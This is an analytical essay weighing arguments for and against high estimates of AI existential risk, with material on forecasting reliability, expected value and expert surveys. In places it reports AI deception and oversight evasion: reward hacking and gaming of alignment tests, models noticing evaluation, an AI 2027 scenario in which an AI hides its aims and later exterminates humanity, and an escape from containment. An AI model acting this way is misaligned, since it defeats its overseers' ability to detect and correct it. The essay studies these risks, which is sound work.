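People who give very low estimates conclude that AI will probably remain controllable as it becomes more capable. Everyday experience gives them some support, since chatbots mostly do what users ask. When users trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, it is still following a person's instructions, so the problem is misuse more than loss of control.

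Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, is much more pessimistic, arguing that people can read the numbers in a network without understanding them. Human upbringing is also a mixed precedent, because some people turn out cruel despite every effort to raise them well. And even if there is an easy way to make AI safe, a careless or hostile developer may not use it.

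Byrnes also doubts that the essay's conclusions would apply to AI trained very differently from today's language models. This creates tension between two arguments for a low estimate. LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop a different kind of AI. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that today's systems do not understand the physical world well enough and that robots will need a completely new kind, the Korean news site iNews24 reported. If he is right, Belrose and Pope have drawn their evidence from the wrong kind of AI. LeCun can still argue that the new systems will be safe, but the good behaviour of chatbots is little evidence that they will be.

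A more basic difficulty is that training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a person presses a thumbs-up button. As long as people press it only when they are satisfied, a model that aims to satisfy them will act exactly like one that aims to get the button pressed. The two behave differently only when the second finds another way to get the button pressed, which a more capable model is more likely to do. Cotra (2026) similarly observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model scores well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has improved its aims or taught it to game the tests.

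Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe misalignment that the company has not noticed is "very unlikely" in its models. Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, its training methods and tests of the models. The report also lists ways the company could be wrong, including that models may know they are being tested more often than the company believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

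In October, METR, a group that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think that safeguards or alignment training would have justified the rating, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

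This does not refute Belrose and Pope, because being unable to rule out misalignment is different from finding it. But their argument needs training to be the reason the risk is low, and METR gave a reason that weakens as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a closer examination using extensive non-public data, again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. LeCun also cited limited ability when he said in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Limited ability is a good reason for a low estimate for this year, but it supports a low estimate for 2050 only if AI stops improving or other protections take over.

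### Adoption is slow and institutions keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform society the way electricity and the internet did. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their argument depends on distinguishing what an AI system can do from how much power it has.

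Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and customers have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, regulation and caution slow adoption further. Throughout this process people decide what a system may do, and they can restrict its access, monitor it, audit it and install automatic cut-offs. They are unlikely to give important work to a system that keeps misreading instructions in minor jobs. So AI should gain power slowly, and mostly where people have learned to control it.

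LeCun made a related argument in Seoul, saying that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

None of this requires AI progress to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that people drawn to their view by disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood it. The mathematical breakthroughs since then do not refute the view, because AI can prove a famous theorem without changing how a hospital works. Recent progress in forecasting is harder to reconcile with their predictions. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, but in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on one test of forecasting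 ability.

The attack on Hugging Face exposes a bigger gap in the argument. It began in a test at OpenAI, not in a product that customers had slowly learned to trust. AI companies use their own models long before hospitals or factories do, so slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection against a failure at one of these companies. OpenAI also said in September 2026 that it had created an "automated research intern". If systems like this speed up AI research, models could become far more capable while most of the economy is still adapting to earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a system confined to a company's computers has little power over the world, but such confinement has already failed at least once.

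Competition also makes it harder to assume that companies will grant access only after careful testing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios.

People could even lose control through slow adoption. Companies and governments might hand decisions to AI one at a time because it makes each one better or more cheaply. After some decades, people might lack the skills or legal power to take them back. The argument from slow adoption is therefore strongest against a sudden takeover. If disempowerment is gradual, slow adoption gives people time to notice the problem, but that helps only if they act.

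### Smaller disasters would come first

Many people who give low estimates expect society to act in time. They think small AI failures are likely to come before large ones and that each would prompt stricter controls, so people would learn to prevent a catastrophe before AI became capable of causing one. The superforecasters who went through Carlsmith's premises were confident that people would contain the damage, which helps explain their low estimates.

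The events of 2026 give the argument some support. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported that, to improve safety, they slowed their reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Several researchers and company leaders now want the whole field to slow down. These were all responses to incidents far smaller than Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold.

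The response was also voluntary and partial. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." New York State Assembly member Alex Bores accused technology companies of calling for restraint in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits.

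A warning can also fail because people disagree about what it means. LeCun saw the incidents as "totally preventable" failures of design and oversight that better engineering would fix. Bessent likewise said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Others saw the same events as evidence that companies are building systems they cannot control. Better sandboxes would satisfy LeCun, but not people who worry that a more capable system might escape those too.

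The argument is weakest when applied to an AI that can anticipate how people will react. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the blogger Scott Alexander and several co-authors published in April 2025, a superintelligent system waits until "it looks like alignment was solved". It avoids causing small disasters that might lead people to shut it down. Developers could make this outcome more likely by mistake, because correcting all the bad behaviour they can see may leave them with systems that behave badly only when nobody can see it. Fewer incidents could then mean either that AI had become safer or that it had become better at hiding bad behaviour.

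The argument assumes that we can learn from AI failures as we do from plane crashes. Investigators learn from each crash and make later flights safer, partly because an aircraft cannot tell that it is being inspected. AI systems too weak to conceal their aims are similar in this respect, so their early failures should teach us a good deal about them. It is much less certain that the lessons would carry over to a system that can deceive its inspectors.

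### Killing everyone is very hard

Some very low estimates rest on the view that even a hostile and very capable AI would probably fail to cause human extinction. Humans live on every continent and on thousands of islands, and some are always on submarines or at polar research stations. A pandemic, war or famine that killed 99% of humanity would still leave about 80 million people. An AI would also depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips until it had machines to replace them, so killing everyone before then would destroy the AI too.

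In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, expects superintelligence to arrive eventually but doubts that machines will try to take over any time soon. He argues that even if they had a motive and superior intelligence, somebody would still have to explain how these lead to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen anyone do this with "nuance and sophistication", and accuses the pessimists of knowing nothing about how wars work.

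*AI 2027* does offer an explanation, which Pinker (2026) quotes with incredulity in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* The AI first covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through the world's major cities, then sets them off with a chemical spray and uses drones to hunt down people in bunkers and submarines. Because it has built its own industry first, the AI no longer needs human workers. But the story requires robots to build at enormous speed, weapons to infect almost everyone unnoticed, and governments to do nothing effective in response. A story this detailed can seem more probable than its individual steps justify.

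Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on any particular story. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against a much stronger opponent. The weaker player can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that a plan doesn't exist because we can't think of it. But chess has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. Pinker, quoted in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), objects that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Designing a pathogen takes laboratory work, which may fail or attract notice. A superintelligence would presumably need fewer attempts, but nobody knows how many fewer.

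AI might also cause extinction without planning to. A commenter on the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that rapid industrial growth could ruin the Earth's climate as a by-product. The commenter also gives a reason to doubt that a victorious AI would kill people on purpose. A fairly weak AI might find killing most humans the easiest way to win a conflict, but a very powerful one could protect itself from us with less than a trillionth of its resources. Its decision would then depend largely on whether it cared about people even slightly.

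These arguments all concern what happens *after* people lose control. The imaginary forecaster put the chance of a permanent loss of control by 2100 at 18%, and the chance that everyone then dies at 50%. If Marcus persuaded her to cut the 50% to 1%, her estimate for extinction would fall from 9% to 0.18%, but her estimate for loss of control would still be 18%. If she regards permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, her p(doom) would hardly change.

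The difficulty of killing everyone is a strong reason to doubt the earliest predicted dates for extinction, because an AI would need time to build an industrial base or develop several weapons. Marcus chose his title to dispute the claim that AI could kill all humans by 2030, and he has a good case. His case against extinction by 2100 is weaker, because by then robots may be doing most of the world's physical work for ordinary commercial reasons.

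### Predictions of doom have a poor record

People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. If forecasts of an AI catastrophe belong with those earlier predictions, they are probably wrong too. Pinker invites the comparison by taking his title from Tom Lehrer's 1959 comic song about nuclear annihilation. He also mocks the date in *AI 2027*, pointing out in late November 2026 that the year it named as most likely was about six weeks away.

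But we would see an unbroken record of failed extinction forecasts however serious the past dangers were, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to record it. The record is more informative about disasters that people would have survived, such as the worldwide famines that some writers predicted for the 1970s. Those failures are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but they are weak evidence about AI in particular, because a forecast about a new technology needs to be checked against how that technology works.

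Pinker's example has not failed yet either. In *AI 2027*, AI surpasses human abilities in 2027, but the killing comes in mid-2030. At publication, its authors called 2027 the single most likely year, and their median estimates were somewhat later. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Nobody can score that estimate. An uneventful 2027 would count against the scenario's timetable but would not refute Alexander's estimate.

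In his open letter, Alexander answers that sceptics have a poor record of their own. He says Pinker has doubted further progress since 2019, when the current model was GPT-2, a predecessor of the one behind ChatGPT. In 2022 Marcus pointed out that models could not yet work out how many trophies are on a table when somebody adds one to the two already there. Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker again doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". By September 2026 an OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

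This is a serious problem for any low estimate that depends on AI remaining weak. It matters less for arguments about adoption, early warnings or the difficulty of killing everyone, because Pinker could make them even if he had predicted every advance correctly. Alexander's evidence is strongest against the expectation that AI will stop improving before it reaches human level. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he sees no compelling reason to expect that at any particular point.

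## Can these probabilities guide decisions?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption to keep AI under control, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should disregard these probabilities, though they accept such forecasting as an academic exercise. Their reason is partly political, since a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept. Stopping companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify, for example, would harm the companies and their users. An expert's estimate of 10% could justify that harm only if somebody could explain where the number came from.

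### Where a probability can come from

Most risk estimates come from counting past cases. A car insurer, for example, looks up how often similar drivers have crashed. Forecasters call such a group a reference class. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

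When there are no past cases, a forecaster can sometimes calculate a probability from theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how big an impact would darken the skies for long enough to ruin farming. For AI, the unknowns are the course of research and the behaviour of governments, which no accepted theory describes. Carlsmith's premises and Growiec and Prettner's formula help organise guesses about these things, but forecasters still have to make them.

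That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

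Even a good record gives us little reason to trust a forecaster's judgement of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true chance. The other does the same, except that she says 1% whenever the true chance is lower, even if it is one in a million. Under the squared penalty described earlier, this raises her average penalty by about 0.0000003 per question, while luck typically moves the score on each question by about 0.3. The two would have to answer about a trillion questions before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of having the better score.

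A trillion questions would be needed only if the two forecasters answered different ones. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both scores in nearly the same way, and about 80,000 would be enough. About 800 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Organisers could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, but only by collecting hundreds of questions about rare events and waiting for the results. Even then, a forecaster who is good at predicting floods and bank failures might be bad at predicting what a superintelligence would do.

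### Three replies

One reply is that a government has to rely on some estimate of the probability, whatever it does. If it lets companies carry on as before, it is assuming that the downsides of intervention would outweigh the harm it might prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar assumption when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim compares the danger under two policies, so it needs the kind of evidence they say nobody has.

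They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so they examine reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk and deliberately leave aside reasons they might underestimate it. This principle is defensible for a liberal state, but it only determines who has to make the case, not how large the danger is. It is also less clear-cut when the people being restricted are imposing a risk on others, since residents who object to a chemical plant next door don't usually have to prove that it will explode.

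Another reply is that rough numbers are better than vague words. Phrases such as "a serious possibility" mean very different things to different people, which can hide disagreements and changes of mind. Numbers can be informative even for an event that seems unique. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still ruling it out. Russia invaded on 24 February. But this is only one success, and forecasters had many earlier wars and troop movements to learn from.

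People also interpret numbers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve "optimist" for a figure about a thousand times lower. The example still supports using percentages, because if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have noticed how far apart they were.

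The third reply is that we can score forecasts of smaller, related events, which the Automated AI Risk Outlook is designed to make possible. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI milestones, provided the milestones are meaningful. Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agreed with the forecast but thought it had little bearing on policy. Forecasts of accidents and attacks are more relevant, but judging by the 2022 tournament, scoring them may not help us decide whose extinction estimate to believe.

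Although 3% and 10% are still not measurements, these replies give a government reason to ask how its decision would change across the range of informed people's estimates, instead of picking one figure or ignoring them all.

### Quoting a figure in public

A probability that helps forecasters argue with one another may still mislead newspaper readers. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, agrees that AI poses serious risks and that researchers should explain how things could go wrong. But Gold thinks that when Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, says "10%", the public assumes the figure comes from evidence and relevant expertise. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but nobody studying AI extinction has anything similar. Gold also points out that Hubinger graduated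 only in 2019. This matters less, because a longer career would not supply the missing data, and Hinton has given the same 10% after decades in the field.

Shendruk (2026) similarly complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the percentage makes a wild claim sound scientific. Her article also shows how easily such figures change when repeated. Hubinger was talking about the next decade, but Shendruk describes the figure as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030.

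Some people who are comfortable with these estimates partly agree. Valentine (2026) explains in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that among regulars on the forum LessWrong, "20%" means something like "unlikely but far from impossible". Most people see probabilities in rain forecasts and surgery odds, so they assume an expert has followed some procedure. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who puts the chance of losing everything at 0.05% and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry, even if the adviser had sincerely believed the figure.

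Valentine suggests giving the number only after saying that there are no good models and that researchers disagree about basic assumptions. But people who quote the number tend to drop the warning. A speaker can also use words instead of a number, which is less precise, or cite a survey median, which is accurate but isn't the speaker's own view.

Harford points out that people make predictions to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to make better decisions, and that even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but had not thought seriously about whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. An exact p(doom) would have the same limitation. Very different futures can produce the same total,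 as in Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, so a government couldn't work out from the number alone which one to prepare for.

### Multiplying probabilities by lives

The standard way to combine a probability with what is at stake is to calculate an expected value. We multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Gowers uses the method to explain why mathematicians might work on AI safety. If they could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million:

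0.001 × 8.2 billion people = 8.2 million lives.

The eight million is an average over all the cases. In 999 out of 1,000 of them, their work makes no difference to whether humanity survives, so it most likely saves nobody.

The calculation requires a cut of 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. Removing a thousandth of a 10% risk would lower it by only 0.01 points and save 820,000 lives in expectation. The starting level doesn't otherwise matter, since a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% saves as many lives as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. So we can use p(doom) to work out the most good an action could do, but not how much it will do. Gowers's 0.1% is only a hypothetical, and there is no evidence yet of what mathematicians can achieve.

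A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates why a low probability of catastrophe can't show that precautions are unnecessary. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid heading for Earth and are confident that people can divert it. The chance of extinction is then close to zero, but only because people will act. Cancelling the mission to divert it because the chance is low would cause the disaster. People who give a low p(doom) may likewise be assuming that governments and companies will take strong precautions.

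Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for situations in which nobody can specify the probabilities. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh accepted that such uncertainty makes expected value harder to apply to extinction. But he argued against abandoning cost-benefit analysis altogether, because it is a disciplined way to account for how much humanity would lose.

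### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Using expected value is much more controversial when the probability is tiny and the stakes include everyone who might ever live. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used 10 million billion (10¹⁶) as a conservative estimate of the future lives that extinction would prevent. Cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million, lives, which would make it better than saving ten million people who are certain to die today.

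Many people see this as a reason to distrust the method. Nobody can tell whether an action reduces the risk by one in a hundred million or one in ten billion, yet the calculated benefit is a hundred times smaller in the second case. An equally tiny chance that the action *raises* the risk would cancel the benefit. If the stakes can be as large as we like, a minute probability can justify almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite.

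The objection is weaker at 1% or 10%, because the argument no longer depends on future generations. One per cent of the people now alive is 82 million. People also face risks of about 1% in ordinary decisions, such as whether to have an operation. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the evidence for the 1% figure but accept the arithmetic. They write that a 10% risk over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority, and that even a 1% risk of a catastrophe that killed billions of people would have drastic policy implications.

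The problem can return when we consider a single action. Even if the total risk is 10%, one researcher's work might lower it by only one part in a billion. We accept such small effects in ordinary safety work, where a single inspection rarely prevents a crash but thousands of inspections make flying safe. However, accident records show that inspections work, and AI safety has no such record for preventing extinction.

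### Risks that governments already tolerate

Official safety limits suggest what the estimates would mean if people treated AI like other dangerous technologies. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing risk of accidental death, which the commission translates into a chance of about 1 in 2 million a year. An AI extinction risk of 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, or 20,000 times that limit. A risk of 0.1% over ten years would still be 200 times the limit.

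Even the sceptical superforecasters' median estimate, 0.38% by 2100, works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 100 times what the commission allows. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliners sets a numerically lower limit, about one in a billion per flight hour for each kind of failure that would destroy the aircraft.

People tolerate much larger risks elsewhere. Road crashes kill around 40,000 Americans a year, so the average American has about a 0.12% chance of dying on the road over ten years. For one person, an extinction risk of 0.1% per decade is therefore no worse than the risk from traffic. But road deaths happen separately and leave society intact, while extinction would kill everyone at once and make recovery impossible. Drivers also get an obvious benefit and have some control over the danger.

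These comparisons show how low an estimate of extinction risk from AI would have to be for it to count as a routine industrial hazard. They don't show that AI companies are breaking an equivalent standard. Engineers calculate the risks of reactors and aircraft from tests and component failure rates, and nobody can yet do that for an AI takeover.

### What national security practitioners would accept

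A limit also depends on what people hope to gain from the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asked people in national security about both the danger and the limit. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys, 87% of them from people who work or have worked for the US government. The project took inspiration from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to weigh the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

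In the survey, 26% of those who answered saw at least a 10% chance that AI will kill more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Respondents thought loss of control far more likely, with a median estimate of 33% that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. They evidently don't expect most such cases to end in extinction, and some may have been thinking of a brief escape that people could reverse.

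Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept, given the potential economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. About 35% of respondents set the limit below 1%, while 26% would accept a risk of 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Their estimates of the risk compared with their own limits as follows:

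| Estimated risk | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range than their limit | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The headline result is that 61% put the risk "at or above" the level they find acceptable. Only 45% put it clearly above that level, and the estimates covered the years to 2050, not the present. The data therefore don't support a passage in the report that describes most experts as believing the risk already exceeds their limit. The 61% also represents only 34 people, less than a third of all 111 respondents.

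Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting respondents through professional networks may have attracted people already interested in AI risk. The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. On the other hand, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before the attack on Hugging Face became public. Practitioners might well give higher estimates now. The result is still useful because it shows that agreement on the probability would not produce agreement on policy. Two officials who both put the risk at 3% would disagree about going ahead if one accepts a risk of up to 1% and the other up to 5%.

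### What changes between 0.1%, 1% and 10%

Spending is the easiest decision on which to test these probabilities. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, notes that US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones also makes a comparison with Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP.

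Take a safety programme that costs 1% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $8,500 per person. It pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.085 percentage points, because 0.085% of $10 million is $8,500. How demanding that is depends on the starting level:

| Risk without the programme | Share of the risk it must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 85% |
| 1% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 0.85% |

If the risk is 0.1%, the programme would have to work almost perfectly to be worth its cost, but at 10% it would be worth buying even if it barely worked. These figures count only the lives of present-day Americans, so including other countries or future generations would reduce how effective the programme needs to be.

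In a January 2025 draft, Jones builds a fuller model, in which the best level of spending is zero at a risk of 0.1%, 8.3% of GDP a year at 0.5% and 15.8% at 1%. The last two figures look too high on the model's own assumptions. At a risk of 1%, spending a full year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 per person. Even the first $8,500, the most effective part, buys about $3,300 worth of safety. Jones seems to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. With this corrected, the best level would be zero at a risk of 1% and about 16% of GDP at 10%. Either way, the answer depends heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk, which nobody knows.

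The probability matters just as much for a pause in AI development, whose main drawback is that it delays AI's benefits. About 62 million people die each year. If the delayed AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a one-year pause would lead to about six million deaths, the same expected number as a 0.075-percentage-point increase in extinction risk. To be worthwhile, the pause would then have to remove three-quarters of a 0.1% risk, but less than a hundredth of a 10% risk. Jones (2023) examined a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* and found that people might rationally accept fairly large risks if AI greatly reduced mortality. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions make a catastrophe *more* likely, a higher p(doom) is a reason to oppose a pause. The size of the risk can therefore guide a decision about a pause only once we know whether the pause would raise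 or lower that risk.

Other measures make sense at all three levels because they are fairly cheap and also prevent ordinary harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the existential risk is negligible. Protecting AI models from theft, reporting serious incidents and testing whether operators can stop a misbehaving agent would all qualify. Among the national security practitioners, 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to detect such an agent, intervene and restore safe behaviour, and another 48% thought it depended entirely on how the system was set up. Respondents also complained that the US government can't test advanced systems without relying on the companies that sell them. Officials could fix that without agreeing on a p(doom), since they need to know anyway whether the systems they buy are reliable.

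## Why informed people disagree

Some people who have spent weeks studying the arguments put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%, and others put it at 20% or more. One side may know things the other doesn't. People may also have chosen their side because of opinions they already held, or because they benefit from giving a particular answer.

### Familiarity with the arguments

If sceptics are unworried only because they haven't encountered the arguments for concern, they should become more worried as they learn about them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for this link between knowledge and worry. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Most of the safety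 researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study, and Field's averages are consistent with there being only seven or eight safety researchers in the sample.

Respondents rated their knowledge of four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" the term, which the detailed figures contradict.) But people can understand the idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means. Machine learning terms could be unfamiliar too, with 41% knowing little or nothing about Markov random fields, a type of statistical model.

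Field found that opinions tended to cluster around two views of AI. People who saw it as a "controllable tool" thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected future systems to have a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many respondents held opinions from both groups. While 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

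The tool camp knew less about AI safety. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But most of the links between familiarity with safety concepts and views on AI risk were weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

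Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. As with the AI Impacts survey, worry could also lead people to read more. Joining a safety fellowship would give someone both the vocabulary and worried colleagues. Knowing the terms also partly shows which community a person belongs to, because they come from a literature written largely by people who take the risk seriously. In the same way, worried researchers might do poorly on a quiz about how slowly factories adopted electric motors.

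An experiment can help separate these explanations. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. The warnings had no clear effect on opinions. But only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reading a text for under five minutes is also a weak test of the effect of education.

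A longer session did change some minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 people at Harvard gave before and after a one-hour event with Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author. Among those who already knew a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Among ten self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered it. The audience had just heard Soares make his case and may have felt some pressure to agree, although the moderator did put counterarguments to him. Soares is also one of the paper's two authors.

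Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as people who did not. Hearing the case for concern for the first time can evidently alarm a receptive audience, but there is little sign here that further study keeps raising people's estimates.

### How people choose their field

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit of AI safety leaders estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. The typical AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave 5% to a similar outcome. The wording may explain part of the gap, since the summit's question covered every cause, including nuclear war. The summit was also about existential risk, so its organisers invited people who already considered the subject important.

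Career choice alone can create a large gap between the average risk estimates of safety researchers and other people in AI. Suppose 10,000 students are about to start careers in AI. A thousand of them put the risk at 30%, and the other 9,000 put it at 2%. One in five of the worried students goes into safety research, but only one in 200 of the others does. The safety field then has 200 worried members and 45 unworried ones, with an average estimate of about 25%. The average among everyone else is 4.3%, lower by a factor of nearly six, even though no one has changed their estimate.

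People who think AI is safe have more reason to help build it, and some who become frightened leave, as Coxon did. But this sorting is far from complete. Hubinger and Carlsmith both joined Anthropic and give double-digit estimates. Some people take jobs at AI companies because they fear the technology and hope to make it safer.

None of this shows that safety researchers are wrong. A doctor may specialise in a disease because she thinks her colleagues underestimate it, and she may be right. But because of this selection, we can learn little about the danger from polls showing that most safety researchers are worried or that most engineers are not.

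Selection also can't explain why people disagreed in the first place. In the example, a tenth of the students were worried before any of them had chosen a career. Even after that sorting, estimates from people at the summit still ranged from 5% to 95%.

### Money and reputation

Many employees of AI companies own shares that could lose value if governments restricted development, so they have a financial reason to believe the risk is manageable. An editorial in *Nature* made the opposite accusation, that companies gain from talk of extinction because the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation. *Big bang, low bar* replies that some of the field's leading scientists share these fears, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and that the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss those fears. That is a good defence of Russell,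 but a scientist's sincere warning can still help companies raise money.

Safety researchers have interests too, since their salaries and grants often depend on funders who take existential risk seriously. A researcher who decided that the danger was negligible would undermine the case for her own job. People on both sides also have reputations to protect, and someone who has spent ten years either predicting an AI takeover or mocking the idea would find it embarrassing to change her mind. Friends and colleagues add to the pressure, especially in a debate where, as Field notes, people have begun calling one another "doomers" and "accelerationists". Some people may also have a private motive for disbelief, such as the fear of new responsibilities that Gowers admitted to.

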